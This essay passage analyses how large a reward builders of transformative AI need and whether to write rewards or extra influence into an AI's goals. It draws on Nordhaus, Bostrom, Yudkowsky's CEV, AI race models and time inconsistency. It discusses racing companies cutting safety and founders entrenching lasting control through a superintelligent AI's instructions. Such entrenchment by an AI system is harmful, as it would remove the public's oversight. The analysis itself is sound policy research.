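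If the same is true of AI researchers, employers can offer them freedom in place of some salary. That freedom would give researchers control over their own work, but not over the people who will live with the AI. Stern's biologists also chose their jobs more than 20 years ago, when nobody was offering them a fortune.

OpenAI's early experience suggests that researchers do care about pay. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that the lab lost people "pretty much only on comp" (compensation). OpenAI created its capped-profit company partly to fix this by giving staff shares, which a charity could not do.

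The sums have since grown much larger. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Several researchers left for Meta soon afterwards. *The New York Times* reported that summer that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down a Meta offer of about $125 million over four years and then accepted one of about $250 million.

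Dario Amodei said in July 2025 that many of Anthropic's staff had refused Meta's offers and that the company would not try to match the offers. Some of those people presumably believed in Anthropic's mission, but they also owned shares that were rising quickly, so we can't tell how much money they gave up. The researchers who did move to Meta joined a company where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

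## How large a reward builders need, and whether to write it into an AI's goals

Meta doubled its offer to get Matt Deitke to join, but he would presumably have kept doing AI research elsewhere for much less. When companies bid against each other for the same few people, most of the money affects where the work happens rather than whether it happens, so from the public's point of view it is largely rent, or payment beyond what was needed to get the work done. The incentive argument can justify at most the smallest reward that would get transformative AI built at all. Nobody knows how large that is, but the rewards of past innovators offer some guidance.

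### What past innovators kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus concluded that American companies had kept only a tiny fraction of the benefits of new technology, while customers got most of the rest. An earlier version of his study put the companies' share at about 2.2 per cent for 1948 to 2001.

Suppose a company finds a way to make a $100 machine for $90. It keeps the whole $10 gain while it still charges $100, but customers get all of it if rivals copy the method and the price falls to $90. Nordhaus therefore estimated the share innovators kept by comparing productivity with profits across the non-farm economy. He counted only profits from innovation, above the normal return on capital. Innovators seemed to keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first, or 70 cents of the $10 in this example. He judged that this share then shrank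 by about 20 per cent a year as others caught up.

The overall figure is lower than 7 per cent because an innovation can go on benefiting people long after its inventor has lost the advantage. If the benefits continue at the same level forever, and we discount future benefits at 10 per cent a year, the innovator's share of the total is roughly:

7% × 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) = 2.3%

This is an average, and some successful companies must have kept far more. It also leaves out the normal returns investors earned and the salaries staff drew. It measures what innovators got, which may differ from what they needed. Some would have done the same work for less, and others may never have started because the likely reward was too small.

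Some investors also expected much more than they got. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's research, suggests that they may have overestimated how much of the value 1990s technology companies could keep, which might explain part of the bubble in those companies' shares. If so, they invested because they hoped for a large reward, and might not have done so if promised only 2 per cent of the value.

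The estimate still counts against the idea that people will innovate only if they can keep most of what they create. But it doesn't show that 2 per cent is the right share for AI builders, because what they need depends on their costs and risks. Suppose they spend $2 trillion and have a one-in-five chance of success. Ignoring interest, they need $10 trillion from a success to break even. If transformative AI is worth $1,000 trillion to the world, $10 trillion is 1 per cent of the benefits, and half of a 2 per cent share would be rent. If it is worth $10,000 trillion, they need only 0.1 per cent, and 95 per cent of a 2 per cent share would be rent.

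AI builders might keep more than past innovators did. Nordhaus's innovators lost their advantage as others copied them, but a company that uses its own AI to improve its products might stay ahead permanently. If the 7 per cent in the formula never shrank, the innovator would keep about three times as much for the same work. Control that lets builders shut out competitors could therefore greatly increase their rent.

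### Incentive wrapping

A project could reward its builders through provisions in the AI's goals, as well as with shares and salaries. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, called this incentive wrapping. The AI might give the people who helped to create it extra resources, or extra influence over what it does.

Bostrom thought that writing a reward for contributors into an AI's goals could make a project more likely to succeed, but would partly compromise the project's own goal. If the goal is to act on the wishes of all humanity, an AI that gives some people's wishes extra weight only approximates what humanity wants. He left the other ethical and strategic issues aside, but wrote in a note that an ethical project should give contributors "at most a modest portion" of the benefits. He compared giving them a bigger share to a charity spending 90 per cent of its income on bonuses for its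 fundraisers and on advertising for more donations.

A superintelligent AI could follow instructions about rewards that would be too hard for a human manager to follow. A manager can count the hours programmers work or the bugs they fix, but the AI could reward them for how much they raised the project's chance of success, judged by what people could reasonably have known beforehand.

That formula would give out a lot of economic rent, because it rewards contribution whether or not the contributor needed a reward. A brilliant programmer who would have worked for nothing gets as much as an equally good one who would otherwise not have joined. An AI able to judge contributions so finely might also be able to estimate the least that each person would have accepted, and give exactly that. This would fit the incentive argument perfectly, but people who held out for more would get more than people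 who joined because they wanted to help. If the reward were influence, the people who had insisted on power would get most of it.

Bostrom also suggests that the AI might find ways to reward people who died before it existed. Such rewards may be fair, but they can't encourage people who are already dead, so the suggestion belongs to the argument from desert.

### The case for equal weight

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky opposed giving builders extra weight in an AI's goals, writing that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else" (Yudkowsky 2004). His paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they were better informed, had thought harder and were more like the people they wish to be. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in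 box B, then in this sense he wants box B. The AI would work out such wishes for everyone alive, act where they broadly agree, and otherwise leave people to make their own choices.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that a few programmers should not seize humanity's future for themselves. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Other people might like to own it too, but they could hardly expect a programmer to choose them. So Yudkowsky asked what general rule they would recommend if they had to leave out their own names, much as people in Rawls's original position choose rules without knowing who they are.

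Dennis's claim fails this test, but the incentive argument may pass it. A rule that gives extra weight to whoever builds the AI contains no names, and people might accept it if they believed nobody would otherwise build the AI.

Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. If builders' wishes get extra weight, everyone has a reason to become a builder or to stop someone else from becoming one. Equal weight leaves much less to fight about, even between people who despise each other's values. He asked what he would say to terrorists who were programming a superintelligent AI and sincerely wanted to get it right. He couldn't expect them to adopt his values, but he could urge them to include everyone, and he concluded that he should do the same. Bostrom largely agreed, although he noted that a selfish group could still try to exclude other people's wishes.

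Everyone may also be owed a share because builders put everyone at risk. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger, so in fairness she should share the benefits if things go well. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the compensation due is so large that it could only be paid by giving everyone a stake in success, so a sponsor's claim to own the outcome is probably false. This is a good argument for sharing the benefits, but it doesn't show that everyone should have an equal say.

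A project that gives everyone equal weight might lose the support it needs. A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, points out that equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter doubts that this would prevent conflict, and suggests that the natural way to prevent it is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away.

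That is the participation condition again, with influence as the reward. The objection is fair, because a project can't succeed if the people it depends on refuse to help. But an investor's present influence is a poor guide to how much influence the investor needs as a reward for helping. An AI that gave people weight in proportion to their existing power would reward many who did nothing to build it and many who would have helped anyway.

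Arbital's proposal would give contributors less than that. Everyone's wishes would count equally, including those of the people who paid for the project. The AI would then work out whether the contributors, if better informed, would find the result too horrible to accept, giving more weight to those who had contributed more. They could approve or reject the result but not change it. After a rejection, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of people's wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else's if they had the power. If the contributors rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down.

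The AI would also ignore any hope contributors had of getting a better deal by rejecting the result, so their vote would protect them from a disaster but not help them bargain. Like a veto over releases, it would block an outcome without letting them choose the replacement.

Some such check may be wise, because giving people equal weight doesn't settle how to combine their wishes. Arbital describes a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in one method, where people negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person among them will rule. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that this suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. A 1 per cent chance of a cruel ruler would then cancel out a 99 per cent chance of a good one, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. The cruel minority could demand almost anything in return for giving up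 that chance. Giving builders extra weight wouldn't fix this, because some builders might be cruel too.

### How much a small share is worth

Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy doubled about six times, to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. Even people who care only slightly about strangers might then be willing to pay for this, because they would give up so little.

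The public could also afford to be generous to builders, since it would hardly miss 1 per cent of an enormous total. Whether that share would satisfy the builders depends on how much they value each further increase in wealth.

Suppose a builder starts with 1 unit of wealth and the AI will create a billion units. Her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Reaching a billion units takes nine tenfold increases, and reaching 1 per cent of that, or 10 million, takes seven. Owning 1 per cent therefore gives her 7/9, or about 78 per cent, of the gain from owning everything. For someone with linear preferences, who values every unit equally, owning 1 per cent brings only 1 per cent of the gain.

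| Share of the billion units | Gain if satisfaction is logarithmic | Gain if preferences are linear |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 10% |
| 1% | 78% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001% | 33% | 0.0001% |

A small share gives the logarithmic builder a larger fraction of the possible gain when the total is larger. If there were only 1,000 units, 1 per cent would be 10 units and would give her just a third of the gain from having all 1,000.

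Bostrom thinks ordinary selfish preferences are closer to the logarithmic pattern. He expects most people to prefer 2,000 extra years of life for certain to a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble offers more years on average. But he notes that money may one day buy things it can't now. A digital mind might live a thousand times longer if it had a thousand times as much computing power, whereas a billionaire today does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire. And for a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happy people, a billion galaxies are worth a billion times as much as one.

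The table shows how close each person comes to the satisfaction of owning everything, but the incentive argument only requires a reward large enough to get them to take part. Suppose the logarithmic builder would find the work as bad as losing half her wealth, and the project has a one-in-ten chance of success. A prize that raised her wealth from 1 unit to 1,024 would be enough, because a one-in-ten chance of ten doublings makes up for one halving. That is about a millionth of the total, so nearly all of a 1 per cent share would be rent.

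The person with linear preferences needs even less. If he invests 1 unit at the same odds, he breaks even with a prize of 10 units. He would like the rest of the billion, but he doesn't need it to invest.

Big prizes are a poor way to attract the logarithmic builder to a project that is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success were one in thirty, the prize would have to double her wealth thirty times, to more than a billion units, so even owning everything would not persuade her. A salary that doubled her wealth whether or not the project succeeded would be enough.

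Builders need a larger reward if they have a better alternative. Suppose each of these two could start a rival project with a 5 per cent chance of winning everything. To give that up, the builder with linear preferences would want 5 per cent of the total, or 50 million units, while the logarithmic builder would accept fewer than 3 units. So a few builders with linear preferences could demand a great deal, but mainly because somebody might be able to win everything.

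### Why a share of decisions is different

The reward discussed so far is wealth. A builder with 1 per cent of the wealth can use it as she likes, whatever the other owners do with theirs. But a decision such as whether to ban a technology everywhere can't be divided among the voters. If she has 1 per cent of the votes, they affect the outcome only when the other votes are almost evenly split.

Bostrom and colleagues think that typical people also value additional power less and less as they gain more of it. Such people would rather be sure of running their own lives than have a one-in-ten chance of running ten people's lives, so secure personal rights would give them most of what they want from power. But a builder who turns down a fortune because it comes without control values power more than most people do.

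We can add control to the example. Let *w* be the builder's wealth and *c* the share of the important decisions that she controls, from 0 to 1. Let *b* be how much she values full control, measured in tenfold increases of wealth:

satisfaction = log<sub>10</sub>(*w*) + *b* × *c*

With all the wealth and all the control, her satisfaction is 9 + *b*. With 1 per cent of the wealth and no control, it is 7. That is 78 per cent of the maximum if *b* is 0, as before, but 50 per cent if *b* is 5 and 7 per cent if *b* is 91. We can't infer *b* from how she feels about money, so we can't conclude from the 78 per cent figure that she would be content without control.

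Even a builder with a high *b* gains a great deal from 10 million units, so she would normally take part in exchange for them. She would refuse only if taking part meant losing something that money can't replace. For instance, she might expect an AI outside her control to entrench values she hates, and prefer that nobody build it. Equal weight for everyone, or a vote like the one Arbital describes, might reassure her. If she still insists on more, premise 2 is true of her.

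Some people who seem to want control could be satisfied with resources. A utilitarian, for example, could fill her own galaxies with happy people without telling others what to do with theirs. But owning a galaxy wouldn't satisfy someone who wants slavery to end everywhere, because that depends on what other people are allowed to do with their shares. That wish is unselfish, but it doesn't entitle anyone to more say than others who care about the question.

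Economic growth makes it cheap to reward builders with resources, but it doesn't reduce what others lose when builders are given control. Everyone can become richer at once, whereas extra weight for builders always means less for everyone else. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 builders a thousand times the normal weight each in a world of 8 billion people. Together they would have about 0.01 per cent of the total, which would do little harm but would hardly tempt anyone who wanted control. To have half the total, they would each need 8 million times the normal weight, and everyone else's say would be cut in half. A "modest portion" of resources can therefore be a splendid reward, but a modest portion of influence is probably too small to bring in the builders who insist on control.

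## How a prize of control affects safety, and whether the promise must be kept

If society offered enough influence to satisfy the builders who insist on it, several companies would probably compete for it, and most would lose. Premise 3 holds that building transformative AI leaves everyone better off. Whether it does depends partly on how carefully people build it, and a team that badly wants to finish first has a reason to skip precautions.

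### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

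In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In equilibrium these effects balance, and no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If there are *n* teams and nobody knows how capable any of them is, the balance comes at:

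*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, µ at 0.8 and *e* at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.8/2, or 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Suppose both teams start at complete safety and one cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/0.8, or 0.0125, which raises its expected value by 0.0125 because losing is worth nothing to it. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The team therefore benefits from the cut, and it keeps benefiting from further cuts until safety has fallen to 0.4.

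If *e* is only 0.4, winning instead of losing is worth 0.4. A team that makes the same cut then gains 0.4 × 0.0125, or 0.005, and loses the same amount. Neither team has a reason to skip precautions, so the chance of disaster is zero.

### What control adds to the prize

The word "enmity" suggests hatred, but *e* measures any gap between winning and losing, including one that comes from the prize. In the table, a disaster is worth 0 to each of the two teams, and µ is still 0.8:

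| What the winner gets | Value of winning | Value of a rival winning | *e* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, while everyone shares the benefits | 10 | 6 | 0.4 | 0% |
| A larger profit | 15 | 6 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Control, including some control over the losers | 15 | 3 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Control that the losers fear as much as a disaster | 15 | 0 | 1 | 60% |

A larger profit makes the race more dangerous, and a prize of control makes it even more dangerous because it also makes losing worse. A founder who loses a race for profit can still use the winner's medicines, but if the prize is control, she may have to live under the decisions of a rival she distrusts.

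People can also hedge against losing a race for profits. A pension fund that owns shares in every leading AI company has little at stake in which one wins. A founder can't hedge this way if the prize is control, because only one person or group can have the final say.

Adding competitors also raises the chance of disaster. With *e* at 0.4, it is zero with two teams, 33 per cent with three and 60 per cent with five. This is awkward for the incentive argument, because the reward is meant to bring in people who would otherwise stay out.

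The zero in the first row is not very reassuring, because it depends on the teams' ignorance. If each team knows its own capability but not the other's, the chance of disaster is about 62 per cent when *e* is 0.4 and 73 per cent when it is 1. If each team knows both capabilities, the figures are 42 and 73 per cent. A bigger gap between winning and losing still adds to the danger, though by less.

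The model also assumes that somebody will build the AI, so it can't show what society would lose if nobody did. And it treats every precaution as a delay, although some precautions probably help a company compete, since a hospital won't buy a system that keeps making mistakes.

### Risks to other people

A company that builds a dangerous AI bears only part of the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful one.

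The economist Li Gan tried to separate this problem from the contest for the prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much computing to spend on making its AI more capable:

| What drives the companies | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
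|---|---|---|
| They compete for the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger it adds | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize, but each still counts only a third of the danger | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three, set to maximise their joint payoff | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest therefore accounts for most of the reduction in risk. But the chance of catastrophe also falls a long way, to 33 per cent, if the companies keep competing and each takes into account all the danger it adds. They race this fast only when there is a prize to win and they ignore the risks they impose on others.

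These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce them. If a head start matters twice as much for winning, the chance of catastrophe in the model rises to 81 per cent, and if it matters half as much, the chance falls to 49 per cent. Gan's prize is commercial leadership, but a prize of control would probably make a head start matter more, because the winner could shut out anyone who came later. Even the common rule accounts only for what the companies would lose in a catastrophe, so the public might want to go slower still.

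Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why even a terrible danger might not stop the race. Suppose a company thinks its AI has a 20 per cent chance of ruining everyone, and a rival is about to release one that is just as dangerous. If the company waits, it faces the same 20 per cent chance of ruin and also loses the prize, so the danger cancels out of its decision, however bad ruin would be. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause or sharing the prize with the losers, whereas a promise of control reserves the prize for the winner.

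Tan's result assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless and that coming second is worth almost nothing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and stop. When the danger is high enough compared with the extra profit, each wants to stop if the other does. Some executives seem to feel this way. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

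In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that see each other's choices immediately never go beyond a certain point. If they see those choices only after a delay, or each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, they can race until a disaster happens. Companies presumably find it harder to trust a rival to stop when stopping means giving up lasting control.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simple race game often chose the unsafe option, even in the version where their own risk could reach 90 per cent. The players weren't running companies, and nobody could die, so the experiment shows only that people can find a race hard to resist.

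### Whether the world builds too little AI

Economists usually worry that people innovate too little. If innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the benefits, as Nordhaus estimated, they will pass up many projects that would benefit everyone else. That is a serious argument for larger rewards, but it leaves out the risks that builders impose on other people.

Suppose a company could finish an AI system a year early, which would gain it $50 billion and everyone else $500 billion. But hurrying adds a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost the company $1 trillion and everyone else $100 trillion. The company expects to gain $40 billion, while everyone else expects to lose $500 billion, so the company's reward for hurrying is too large. If the added chance were only 0.1 per cent, everyone else would expect to gain $400 billion, and the reward would be too small. People who disagree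 about the danger will therefore disagree about which case applies.

Lack of money is not an obvious problem at present. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the year, which is nearly three times the level of two years before, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the total for five large companies at up to $828 billion and reported that the amount of spending had alarmed shareholders.

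Some of these data centres will do ordinary work. A great deal of the money for Anthropic and OpenAI came from people who had no control, though a defender of incentives can say that money is being invested now because builders already expect control. It would take a strong argument to show that the world now needs a bigger prize to get AI built at all.

### Rewarding careful builders

The best reply is that somebody will build transformative AI anyway, and if careful builders drop out, only careless ones will be left, so society should help the careful ones win. Gan's results partly support this, since one company slowing down alone reduces the danger much less than a rule that binds everyone.

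The reply assumes that people can tell who is careful and that careful builders stay careful when the prize grows. The second assumption is doubtful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible people to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a careful builder who races because she fears a careless rival may help to create one.

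Suppose a careful company's AI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a careless company's AI would have a 40 per cent chance, and each company is equally likely to finish first. The overall chance of disaster is 25 per cent. Society then promises control to whoever finishes first. The careful company invests more and now finishes first 60 per cent of the time, but both companies hurry, which raises their chances of causing a disaster to 20 and 50 per cent. The overall chance rises to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50, or 32 per cent, even though the careful company wins more often.

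If society instead rewards only companies that pass demanding safety tests, both have less reason to hurry. If the careful company then wins 70 per cent of the time and the original chances of disaster stay the same, the overall chance of disaster falls to 19 per cent. The reply is therefore a good argument for a reward that depends on safety, but it doesn't show that the reward has to be control or justify a prize for finishing first.

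Such a reward needs trustworthy tests. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies move.

### After the AI exists

Suppose, despite all this, that a government promises a founder control and she builds the AI. The promise was meant to get her to build it, and she already has. Taking control back wouldn't undo that, and it might leave everyone else better off.

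Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best beforehand but the planner would do better to abandon it later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even to a government that wants only what is best for its citizens.

A standard example is a tax on capital, which *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), a background paper for their Nobel prize, sets out in general form. Suppose a government needs $60 billion. It promises to tax savings at only 20 per cent, and people save $50 billion. The government plans to raise $10 billion from savings and $50 billion from wages. But once people have saved, they can't undo that decision, whereas a high tax on wages still discourages them from working. So the government does best by taking all $50 billion of the savings and only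 $10 billion from wages. People see this coming and save nothing, and the government has to take all $60 billion from wages. Everyone ends up worse off than if the government had been able to bind itself to its promise.

Builders who expect to lose control once they succeed will likewise give the promise less weight at the start. This is the hold-up problem again, with the public changing the terms.

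A government can also fail to stick to a refusal. In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government would rather that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but people build them because they know it will build dams once the houses are there. A government might similarly announce that no founder will ever get lasting control, then give in when the system is nearly finished and its founder threatens to leave. Founders who expect this have a reason to start without any promise and make their demands late.

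### Legitimate expectations and the last project

Breaking the promise might also wrong the founder. Rawls thought that people who do what just public rules encourage acquire legitimate expectations, which others must honour regardless of those people's moral worth. So a founder who spent ten years on an AI because the law promised her control has a complaint if the government changes its mind. Econlib's *Rules and Justice* gives a similar reason: people who rely on a rule make themselves vulnerable to others who break it.

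But Rawls tied these claims to just arrangements. *Legitimate Expectations in Theory, Practice, and Punishment* (2017) points out that probably no actual society has a fully just scheme, which makes it hard to say what his account implies in practice. A more reasonable view is that people can still rely on some laws, but a promise has less force the more unjust its contents are. A promise of shares or a board seat can bind a government, but a government has no right to give someone permanent rule over other people, and those people never agreed to it.

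Persad (2017) argues in *Downward mobility and Rawlsian justice* that legitimate expectations give people no special protection against losing an advantaged position. If the law promised a founder ten years of control, the founder may have a claim to those years, but not to remaining powerful afterwards.

The government could also pay her for what it takes, as it does when it takes people's houses to build a railway. This may be a fair way to honour her claim. But if premise 2 is true of her, it doesn't preserve the incentive, because the prospect of compensation won't reassure a founder who won't work for money alone.

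The other reason to keep the promise is that later investors are watching. Suppose everyone else would gain 50 units if the government broke its word, but would lose 200 units if a later project of the same kind then failed to find investors. If *p* is the chance that there will be such a project, and a broken promise would certainly sink it, the government should keep its word when:

*p* × 200 > 50

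The government gains by keeping its promise only if *p*, the chance that it will need such investors again, is more than 25 per cent. For ordinary inventions the chance is close to certain, because people will always want to develop new drugs. Transformative AI may be different. If it can do the research itself and fund later projects, the world may never again need private investors to risk so much on one project. If *p* is 5 per cent, the expected loss from breaking the promise is 10 units, which is less than the government gains by breaking it.

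Some promises are still worth something. A government that seizes one company may frighten people who hold government bonds or rely on its treaties, and investors may be needed to fund several more generations of AI. But builders can also foresee the last project that needs investors. If they expect the government to have no further use for its reputation after that, they won't trust its promise of control and will want control that nobody can take back, which is the most dangerous kind to offer.

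### Control that expires

Patents handle a similar conflict with a time limit. Kydland and Prescott noted that once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but hardly anyone recommends this. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the higher prices for customers.

Whether temporary control would still attract builders depends on how much they care about the distant future. Suppose a founder values each year of control equally, apart from discounting later years at a fixed annual rate:

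| Length of control | Share of permanent control's value at 10% a year | At 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 49% | 19% |
| 20 years | 85% | 45% |
| 50 years | 99% | 77% |

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, which is typical for a business investment, twenty years of control is nearly as good as permanent control. A time limit should therefore do little to deter investors who want control mainly to protect their returns, but it would put off someone who wants to shape the next thousand years.

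A limit would also make the race less intense. If it lowered the value of winning from 15 to 12 and raised the value of a rival winning from 3 to 6, *e* in the first model would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

The starting date matters a great deal. If seven years of control begin when investors put in their money, they may run out before the AI is useful. If they begin when transformative AI arrives, the founder might have time to make her position permanent. A condition such as the one at Anthropic, where the founders' special share ends if too few of them remain, sets no date.

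An agreement to give up control later is time-inconsistent too, since the founder has good reason to accept the limit beforehand and to resist it once it takes effect. A patent holder can do little to resist expiry, because a patent is worthless once courts stop enforcing it. Votes and board seats also depend on courts, so they can expire reliably as long as courts remain stronger than companies. But a founder who sets the instructions of an AI that courts rely on might not need courts to enforce her control. If a superintelligent AI gave her wishes extra weight, the expiry date would have to be part of its goals from the start, and people would have to trust it to work the first time.
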